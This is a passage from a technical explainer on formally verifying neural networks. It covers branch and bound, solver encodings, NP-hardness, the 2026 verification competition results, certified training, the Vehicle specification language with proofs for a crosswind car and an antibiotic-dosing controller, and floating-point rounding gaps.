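The unstable neuron is the only obstacle, so the verifier can split the problem according to the sign of that neuron's input:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs x₁ − x₂, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, and f = x₁ + x₂.

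Neither 2x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ can be negative in the square, so the contract holds for all its points.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem if they are inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. Once it has fixed the signs of all the unstable neurons, the network is linear on that part, and a linear program can find its exact minimum there. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ parts, so for ReLU networks the method always finishes in principle. It is sound and complete. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and if all of them were unstable there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ parts, but in practice the bounds usually rule out large groups of parts at once.

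A verifier can also split the domain, for example by dividing the square into smaller squares of side w. Interval bounds give a lower bound of −w for every small square along the bottom edge. Linear relaxation proves the contract on all the small squares except the one at (0, 0), where its lower bound is −w/2. That square stays undecided however small w is. If the contract were f ≥ −0.01 instead, squares of side 1/64 would be small enough for linear relaxation to prove it. Splitting therefore works for contracts that hold with some margin, but it can run forever when there is no margin.

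The number of inputs also matters, because halving each input's range once gives 4 parts for f but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values. Ladner and colleagues describe PyRAT, a tool that splits the inputs of smaller networks and the neurons of larger ones.

The method works equally well with weights that nobody chose by hand. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows two networks with the same structure. One computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The other has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03, and it isn't obvious what it computes. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it seems to approximate the larger input. On the unit square, the signs of its neurons divide the domain into three parts. Finding the largest error in each part shows that the output is always too high, by between 0.062 and 0.148, with the largest error at (1, 0).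 The two tests had smaller errors, 0.049 and 0.026, though their inputs lie outside the square.

### Using a solver

Another approach is to translate the network and the contract into a set of constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. For the second neuron, let y be its output and let a be a switch that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a.

If a = 1, the constraints force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints on both whole-number and real variables, can then minimise x₁ + x₂ − y. The minimum is 0, which proves the contract. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints would together allow y to reach (z + 1)/2, which is the upper line from the linear relaxation. Solvers typically start with this looser problem and branch on the switches, so this approach has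 much in common with branch and bound.

Reluplex, from 2017, adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If a neuron's output isn't the ReLU of its input, Reluplex adjusts one of them and continues. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repeated adjustments fail. NeuralSAT, a current tool, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron signs can't lead to a counterexample, it records that combination and skips other parts of the search that contain it.

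Albarghouthi notes that researchers call these constraint-based methods complete and methods that compute bounds approximate. Leading tools now combine the two. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as correct, because its bounds always contain the true outputs, and complete for ReLU networks, because it eventually gives a true or false answer.

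Not every competing tool is sound. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation and reports a contract as proved if it finds no violation in that range. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Why some contracts are hard to prove

Branch and bound can take exponentially long, and probably no method avoids this for every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle.

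The puzzle, called 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such puzzles. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) converts a puzzle with n variables into a network with one hidden layer and one output. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The output has two parts:

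g(x) = (sum over variables of |xᵢ − ½|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − t)).

Suppose a Boolean formula has n variables and consists of clauses that must all be satisfied, each by at least one of its terms. A ReLU network can encode it as g(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ_c ReLU(1 − t_c), with each input xᵢ between 0 and 1. For each clause c, t_c adds up xᵢ for every variable that appears without "not" and 1 − xᵢ for every variable that appears with it. Two ReLU neurons can compute |xᵢ − ½| as ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½). The first sum in g is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, the second sum is zero only if every clause is satisfied. Therefore g(x) reaches n/2 exactly when x satisfies the formula, so the contract "g(x) < n/2 for every x" holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

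For example, take the two clauses "A or B" and "not A or not B". The network is

g = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At (1, 0), g = ½ + ½ − 0 − 0 = 1, which is n/2. This is a counterexample to the contract, and it corresponds to the solution in which A is true and B is false. Adding the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B" makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the output never rises above 0 and the contract holds. Puzzles with two variables per clause are easy to solve by other means, but those with three are hard in general.

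A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a counterexample is itself in NP, so it is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in that class. "Complete" has a different meaning in "complete verifier". *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the hidden layer needs only 2n + m neurons for n variables and m clauses. The difficulty comes from ReLU, because without it the network would be linear and a linear program could check the contract quickly.

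Contracts are even harder to prove for recurrent networks, which can read sequences of any length. Bollig covers a proof that no algorithm can always determine whether such a network accepts at least one sequence. If the length is fixed, the network can be unrolled into a feedforward one, and this limit no longer applies.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks.

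### The 2026 competition

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. They scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related problems) gets 100.

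According to Ladner and colleagues, 13 tools took part, compared with seven in 2025. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. These were the top four tools:

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Contracts proved | Contracts refuted | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
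| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck uses similar methods. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of what branching adds. It runs a gradient search and then computes bounds with linear relaxation, but never splits a problem. It refuted 1,007 contracts, not far below the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544. Part of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

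The original checks on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the contracts and refuted the other 47.

The winner solved 94 per cent of the problems overall, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the problems concern the small sentence classifiers in safeNLP, and the winner solved all of those. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

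| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Domain of each contract | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | A small region around one photograph | 177 of 200 |
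| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Changes to every pixel | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its contracts are to prove. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its contracts. The first 15 took between 9 and 27 seconds each. If only a few pixels can change, or all of them only very slightly, most neurons probably keep the same sign throughout the domain, which leaves few neurons to split on. The last three contracts took about 18 minutes each. These proofs cover only small regions around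 18 photographs.

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. This makes the contract harder to check without changing whether it holds.

The vision transformers account for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The benchmark's designers kept these models unusually small, with two or three layers, and removed every photograph for which a gradient search found a counterexample or simple bounds gave a proof, so only harder cases remained. Transformers contain softmax and products of computed values, which are curved functions. Splitting never turns them into straight pieces as it does with ReLU, so the verifier has to keep narrowing the ranges until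 its approximations are close enough. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but no other tool confirmed many of these proofs, and Ladner and colleagues caution that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any contract. These networks restrict many of their values to −1 or +1, so a tiny change in the input can switch a value from one to the other.

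Contracts that cover the whole input space are feasible to prove only for much smaller networks. Athavale and colleagues verify a form of global robustness in which any two nearby inputs must get the same label if the network is confident about both. They report that earlier tools could handle 15 ReLU neurons. Their tool handles up to 500 in a single layer, or six layers of 50, with as many as 561 inputs. One of their test networks classifies particles at CERN.

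### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that its contracts are easier to prove. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. Adversarial training searches near each example for an input with a high error and reduces the error there. This can make the network more robust, but doesn't necessarily make the robustness easy to prove. At each step, certified training computes bounds, often interval bounds, on the outputs for the whole region around an example. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the largest error that those bounds allow.

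The network f shows why this can make a model less accurate. Suppose its second neuron has an adjustable weight w:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w × ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For positive w, the interval lower bound is −w, so training that penalises a negative bound will push w towards 0. At w = 0, interval bounds prove f ≥ 0 without splitting, but the output at (1, 0) is now 1 instead of 0. If 0 was the correct answer there, the network has become easier to verify by becoming less accurate, even though the original network also met the contract.

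The earlier CIFAR-10 figures belong to two of six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues compare. Their training combined interval bounds with adversarial examples. CNN-7 has seven layers. Standard accuracy is the share of test photographs classified correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness. Each network had 10,000 contracts, one per photograph, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per contract.

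| Photographs and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

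Networks with ordinary training can classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so even the 83.54 per cent in the first row is a considerable loss of accuracy. The networks trained for 8/255 lose far more.

In the first row, the gap between standard and certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points. If all the timeouts occurred on correctly classified photographs, they account for 6.58 of these points, and for the other 10.92 the verifier found a small change that alters the label. That assumption is likely true because a misclassified photograph is itself a counterexample. The contract may still be true for photographs that timed out, so certified accuracy is only a lower bound on the share of photographs for which it is true.

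This means the published figures don't show which of the networks in the first two rows is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts. If all the unresolved contracts were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.61 per cent, compared with 72.62 per cent for the narrower network.

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 contracts timed out, after about 35 days of computing time. The competition used 60 of the 60,000 as a benchmark, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more than 33.

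## How is a contract written as a type and used to prove a whole system safe?

A verifier can prove that a network's outputs stay within certain limits, but the people who build a car want to prove that it stays on the road. To use the network's proof in the car's proof, they have to write the network's contract in a language that both proofs share. Types already play this role in ordinary software. Once a type checker has established that `abs` returns a natural number, it can rely on that fact in every program that calls `abs`.

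### Networks in languages with refinement types

In *Neural networks, secure by construction* (2020), Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues tried the most direct approach, defining the network in a language that has refinement types. They wrote two libraries, StarChild for F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell. Both languages pass the conditions in a type to an SMT solver. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) had explained that F* is appealing because its compiler can translate the whole definition of a network into the solver's logic, whereas a proof in Python couldn't refer directly to the objects that implement the network.

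Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, show the method on a single neuron that computes "and":

neuron(x₁, x₂) = S(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.9)

S returns 1 if its input is at least 0, and otherwise returns 0. The inputs may be slightly off, so an input counts as true if it is within 0.1 of 1. The contract for two true inputs is then a refinement type:

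x₁:{v:ℝ | |1 − v| ≤ 0.1} → x₂:{v:ℝ | |1 − v| ≤ 0.1} → {y:ℝ | y = 1}

The sum inside S is smallest when both inputs are 0.9, where it equals 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.9 = 0. S maps 0 to 1, so the type is correct, but it has no margin and would be false with a tolerance of 0.11.

The documentation for *StarChild* has a similar example with a tolerance of 0.24, but its neuron ends in a sigmoid, a smooth curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The contract requires outputs of exactly 0 or 1, so a true sigmoid cannot satisfy it. At the inputs 0.24 and 1.24, for example, the curve gives about 0.12 where the contract requires 0. The contract can hold only if straight line segments replace the curve, a substitution that Komendantskaya and colleagues recommend. They point out that developers rarely care which of many equally accurate networks they use, so developers can verify a simplified network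 and deploy it.

Network size was the main obstacle. StarChild came with two example classifiers for small pictures of clothing, and F* could not handle the larger one. Judging by its file name, one of the models has 100 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, or about 7,100 parameters. An ordinary digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons has 101,770. Komendantskaya and colleagues calculate that each of its 784 inputs would appear at least 1,280 times in the solver's formula, and expect this to overwhelm any SMT solver. Kokke and colleagues likewise concluded that these solvers don't scale to the sizes that network verification requires.

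Komendantskaya and colleagues also proposed treating a type as a description of every acceptable network. If the checker rejects one network, the developer can train and check another, so training becomes a search for a function of the right type. Later tools kept this idea but used specialised verifiers for the proof about the network.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to typed specifications

Those verifiers could handle much larger networks, but their input format was far cruder than F*. A robustness contract for a digit classifier takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0, because the format cannot refer to an image as a whole. Cordeiro and colleagues add that users had to negate the contract by hand, since the file describes a counterexample, and that nobody had formally defined what a file meant. According to Ladner and colleagues, each tool had its own parser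 and accepted subtly different syntax.

Two research groups built higher-level languages on top of this format. CAISAR extends WhyML, a typed language for verifying ordinary programs, with vectors, data sets and networks. It can send one specification to many verifiers and have several of them work together. But it lacks dependent types, so it can't record an input's size in the input's type. Vehicle can, as in the digit classifier's type, but it connects to fewer verifiers. Unlike CAISAR, Vehicle also connects to interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step.

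VNN-LIB 2.0 brings some of this rigour into the shared format through a formal grammar and type rules. A file can now state the type of each network and relate inputs to outputs using arithmetic, including non-linear arithmetic. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. Most tools could read most of these files, and fell back on version 1.0 when a file used something they didn't support. The organisers want to drop the old format next year.

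### Dividing the proof

Suppose N is a network, S is the ordinary software that calls it, and W is a model of the world in which the software acts. The complete system is W(S(N)), and the goal is to prove that it has a safety property Φ. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide this into two proofs, connected by a contract ψ for the network:

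- ψ(N)
- for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural network verifier can handle the first, because it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. The second doesn't mention the network's weights, so a person can prove it in a theorem prover, using ordinary mathematics about distances and speeds. If developers retrain or replace N, they need a new proof of ψ for the new network but can keep everything else.

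The main alternative to a theorem prover is a tool that computes which states the whole system can reach, one step at a time. Such tools are automatic, but Daggitt and colleagues report that they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. A theorem prover can use induction to cover every future step at once.

Other researchers had already combined the two kinds of proof, but they did it by hand, so no program checked that both proofs used the same contract.

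### A car in a crosswind

The standard example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives in a crosswind along a straight road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road, with some error. At each step, a controller receives the current and previous readings and changes the car's sideways velocity.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, describe the car's state with four numbers: the wind speed w, the position p, the sideways velocity v and the sensor reading s. If d is the change in wind speed, e is the sensor's error and a prime marks the new value, one step is

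- w′ = w + d
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + e
- v′ = v + controller(s′, s)

All four numbers start at 0. The theorem is that if the wind never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, then p always stays between −3 and 3.

The proof requires the controller to meet this contract:

for every x and y, if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

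Here x is the current reading of the car's position and y is the previous one. If the car keeps drifting at the same rate, it will next be at x + (x − y) = 2x − y. The controller must return a number that, when added to this prediction, gives a result within 1.25 metres of zero. If the readings are 1.5 and then 2, the prediction is 2.5, so the controller must return a number between −3.75 and −1.25.

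To see why this is enough, number the steps and let pₙ be the position at step n. The next position is

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + vₙ + wₙ₊₁.

The new velocity is vₙ = vₙ₋₁ + controller(sₙ, sₙ₋₁), and the new wind speed is wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + dₙ₊₁. The controller can't observe vₙ₋₁ or wₙ, but their sum is the distance the car moved in the last step, pₙ − pₙ₋₁. Substituting gives

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ − pₙ₋₁ + controller(sₙ, sₙ₋₁) + dₙ₊₁.

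The controller doesn't know the positions either, only the readings. Each position equals its reading minus the sensor's error, so

pₙ₊₁ = [controller(sₙ, sₙ₋₁) + 2sₙ − sₙ₋₁] − 2eₙ + eₙ₋₁ + dₙ₊₁.

By the contract, the part in square brackets is less than 1.25 in size. The current sensor error counts twice and contributes at most 0.5, the previous one contributes at most 0.25, and the wind contributes at most 1. Therefore

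|pₙ₊₁| < 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3,

and the car is still on the road. Its next reading is off by at most 0.25, so it is below 3.25 in size. The controller's next two inputs then satisfy the precondition again, and the argument repeats for the following step. At the start the readings are 0 and at most 1.25, so the induction can begin.

The same calculation explains the number 1.25, which is what remains of the 3 metres after subtracting 1.75 for the wind and the sensor. It also shows that the task doesn't need a network, because the formula y − 2x meets the contract exactly and would keep the car within 1.75 metres of the middle. Daggitt and colleagues call their network of more than 20,000 nodes "complete overkill" for this. They chose it to show that the method works on networks that a theorem prover couldn't represent. Earlier proofs in the prover Coq had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

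### The embedding gap

The contract above is in metres, but networks usually learn better from rescaled inputs. In a later version of the example, the car's software converts each reading x from the range −4 to 4 into a number between 0 and 1:

x₀ = (x + 4)/8.

It converts the previous reading y into x₁ in the same way. A verifier sees only the network, so it needs the contract in terms of x₀ and x₁. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Since x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4,

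2x − y = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

If y₀ is the network's output, the postcondition becomes

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ < 5.25.

This is the same contract, but someone who knows about cars would have trouble recognising it. One proof concerns metres and the other concerns rescaled numbers, so somebody must show that the two match. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in a later work also titled *Vehicle*, call this problem the embedding gap. Developers usually write the contract separately for the training code, the verifier and the theorem prover, and rely on their own judgement that all three versions agree.

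Forgetting to convert the postcondition can make a proof worthless. Suppose the verifier checks the unconverted condition |y₀ + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25. When both readings are 3 metres, x₀ and x₁ are both 0.875, and an output of −1 passes because −1 + 0.875 = −0.125. In metres, the sum is −1 + 6 − 3 = 2, which breaks the real contract and could put the car 3.75 metres from the middle.

In Vehicle, the user writes the contract in metres and includes the conversion as a function. The compiler rewrites the contract in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, using standard methods for eliminating variables from equations and inequalities. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

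### One specification, three uses

A Vehicle specification for the crosswind controller is about a dozen lines long. It declares that the controller takes two real numbers and returns one, defines the safe inputs and outputs, and ends with a property that begins "forall x". Vehicle translates that property into a loss for training, queries for a verifier and code for a theorem prover.

**Training loss.** Networks often fail to learn such a contract from data alone, so developers add it to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. True and false won't work for this purpose, because training needs to know whether a small change to the weights brings the network closer to meeting the contract. A differentiable logic replaces true and false with numbers that measure how badly a condition fails. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, gives an example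 in which 0 means true and 1 means false. If a and b are the numbers for conditions A and B, the rules are

- "A or B" becomes a × b
- "A and B" becomes a + b − ab
- "not A" becomes 1 − a

These rules agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but not for values in between. If a is 0.5, then "A and A" becomes 0.75, so repeating a condition changes the loss without changing the meaning. "A or not A", which is always true, becomes 0.25. Other logics avoid some of these problems but have different drawbacks. Vehicle offers five logics. Daggitt lists the trade-off between logical properties and practical performance as an open question, along with the right treatment of "for every". Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) study such logics inside a theorem prover in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*.

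A low loss doesn't prove that a network meets its contract. For the crosswind controller, the loss at one pair of readings could be the amount by which |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| exceeds 1.25, or 0 if it doesn't. A loss of 0 at every pair would mean the controller stays within the limit everywhere, but training evaluates only a sample of pairs. Suppose the network exceeds the limit by 0.1 on a thousandth of the domain and obeys it elsewhere. The average loss is 0.0001, but the network still violates its contract. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, how to train a network so that it is guaranteed to meet its contract is an open problem.

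**Verifier queries.** Vehicle negates the contract and splits it into cases. The crosswind contract produces two queries, one for each way to break it:

- Are there x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75?
- Are there x₀ and x₁ in the same range for which 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25?

The contract holds if both answers are no. The 2022 version of Vehicle used the verifier Marabou partly because each query combines inputs and outputs in one inequality, which many faster tools couldn't handle at the time. Vehicle can prove only what its verifier can prove. If a user writes a contract that the verifier doesn't support, such as one that multiplies two variables, Vehicle rejects it and reports which part caused the problem.

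The third translation, into theorem-prover code, declares the network as a function with a type but no definition, and states the contract as a fact about that function. The person writing the safety proof can use this fact in the induction but can't use the network's internal details.

A developer might retrain the network after the proof is finished, and the proof would then rely on a contract verified only for the old network. To prevent this, Vehicle stores the verifier's result with a hash of the network's file, a short code that changes if the file does. When the prover rechecks the proof, it calls Vehicle to compare the stored hash with the current file's. This is much faster than rerunning the verifier, which matters because some provers recheck a proof several times a minute as a person edits it.

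Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues used the theorem prover Agda to prove that the translations into losses and queries preserve the meaning of the specification. For the translation into theorem-prover code, the 2026 work gives a shorter pen-and-paper argument, which assumes that Vehicle's type checker has no bugs.

### Results in four provers

At first Vehicle worked only with Agda. The 2026 version also supports Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, a commercial system that banks use. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four.

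| Prover | Dependent types | How the proof uses the network's contract | Detects a changed network file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Yes | As a fact that Vehicle confirms | Yes |
| Rocq | Yes | As an axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | No | As an assumption of the theorem | No |
| Imandra | No | As an axiom | No |

The provers differ in what they can express. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions instead. This is safe only if the network doesn't use functions such as tanh, whose values usually aren't fractions. Isabelle/HOL can't put the size of an input in an ordinary type, so Vehicle defines a new type that contains only lists of numbers with the right length, much like a refinement type.

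Supporting each new prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle itself, compared with about 60,000 for training and verification. Daggitt and colleagues use this to argue for a separate language, because if they had built everything inside one prover, users of other provers would have had to start again. They also doubt that machine-learning engineers would agree to work in a theorem prover.

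However, none of the four provers checks the proof about the network. They accept the contract because Vehicle reports that Marabou proved it, so a bug in either program could make the theorem false. This is a realistic concern, since Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three leading verifiers. It would be better if the verifier wrote out its proof in a form the prover could check. Imandra already has a checker for Marabou's proofs, but Vehicle doesn't use it yet.

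### A device that doses an antibiotic

The crosswind model moves in steps, but many real systems change continuously. As a harder test, Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq to verify a simulated medical device that gives a patient repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They aimed to prove that the concentration stays at or below a safe limit, C_safe, at every moment and after any number of doses.

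They use a standard equation from pharmacology. If a patient receives a dose D at time 0, its contribution to the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D × kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)).

V is the volume of blood, kₐ measures how fast the body absorbs the drug and kₑ how fast it eliminates it. The concentration rises from 0, peaks at time

t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ),

and then falls. The network's contract is that the current concentration c plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit:

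c + C(D, t*) ≤ C_safe.

The proof also requires the device to wait at least t* between doses. By the time it gives a new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most C(D, t*). The total therefore stays below C_safe until the next dose, when the concentration again satisfies the network's precondition, as in the car example.

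In their example, kₐ is 3.5 and kₑ is 4.5. The peak is then about 0.32 × D/V, so the contract limits the dose to about 3.1 × V × (C_safe − c). If the concentration is already at the limit, the network must prescribe nothing. A second contract rules out negative doses.

The peak involves exponentials and logarithms, which Marabou can't handle. The Vehicle specification therefore replaces the two exponentials with slightly higher or lower numbers so that the peak is never underestimated, and Rocq proves that these numbers are valid bounds. The complete Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses existing libraries for derivatives and continuity. It holds for any distinct positive kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks the network only for specific values, so it must be run again for a patient with different ones. Daggitt and colleagues trained the network with Vehicle's loss, and Marabou then proved the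 contract. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever.

The theorem rules out an overdose but not a useless treatment. A network that always prescribes nothing would also satisfy both contracts. The proof doesn't establish whether the doses are large enough to cure an infection, which depends on training.

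### What the models leave out

Both theorems are about equations that a real car or patient may not follow. If the car's sensor is wrong by 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, the bound on its position rises from 3 to 3.75 metres and the car may leave the road, even though the network still meets its contract. The crosswind model puts no limit on the wind or the car's sideways velocity. If the wind strengthens by 1 at every step for 100 steps, the model's car moves sideways against it at a speed of about 100, which no real car could do. The model also checks the car's position only once per step.

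The equation for vancomycin treats the body as a single container of blood and assumes that kₐ and kₑ stay constant. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail, the body eliminates the drug more slowly, and the real peak may be higher than the one in the proof. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed models exist. They also describe the car as a toy example, since a real controller would have to reach destinations and avoid obstacles.

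### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar structure for AI systems in general, especially those whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
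- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

In the crosswind example, the world model is the set of equations for the wind and the car, the specification is |p| ≤ 3, and Marabou and the theorem prover together act as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees. If the world model assigns probabilities to events, the proof might show only that the chance of harm is below some limit.

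Most of the controversy concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs about the physical world can cover at best rough approximations of it over short periods. A few equations can describe a car in a crosswind, but proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of everything it might do in a human body, and nobody has such a model.

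Supporters reply that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict what will. The crosswind model, for example, allows the wind to change by up to 1 per step. But a cautious model can make the proof impossible. If the wind could change by more than 2.25 per step, the wind and sensor terms alone could add up to more than 3, and no controller could make the proof work. Like Zheng and colleagues, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a monitor and a backup controller, in case something happens that the model doesn't allow. This helps only if the monitor detects the problem in time and the backup is safe in a situation that the model doesn't cover.

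The specification is a problem too, because nobody can write a formula for "harm". Supporters propose starting with specific harms in limited settings, such as an overdose or a car leaving the road. That makes the approach more practical but narrows what it guarantees.

A third objection is that nobody can verify networks as large as the leading AI models, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't think this is always necessary. A powerful AI system could help people write the world model and the specification, then design a smaller controller and prove that it is safe. People would not have to trust the powerful system, because a simple program can check the proof. They would still have to judge whether the world model and specification were right, and the AI system's mistakes in them could be hard to spot.

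Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency partly funded the work by Ślusarz and colleagues on differentiable logics through a grant from its Safeguarded AI programme. In June 2026, Daggitt counted 22 contributors to Vehicle from seven universities, and listed a drone controller and a network intrusion detection system among its uses. The complete proofs are still for small systems such as the car and the dosing device. Daggitt and colleagues have not yet translated the standard benchmarks for neural control systems, because these need non-linear contracts and the existing solvers for such contracts don't support VNN-LIB 2.0.

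## What can make a proved contract fail in the deployed model?

A verifier proves a contract for a mathematical function, but a car or a medical device runs a program on a chip. To apply the proof to the program, engineers have to assume that the chip's arithmetic matches the verifier's, that the file they verified describes the model they run, and that the verifier has no bugs. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the verified network and the running one.

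### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, so the chip has to round most results to make them fit. Every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) fits, but just above that only even ones do. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 therefore rounds back to 16,777,216, and the order of an addition can change its result:

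- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

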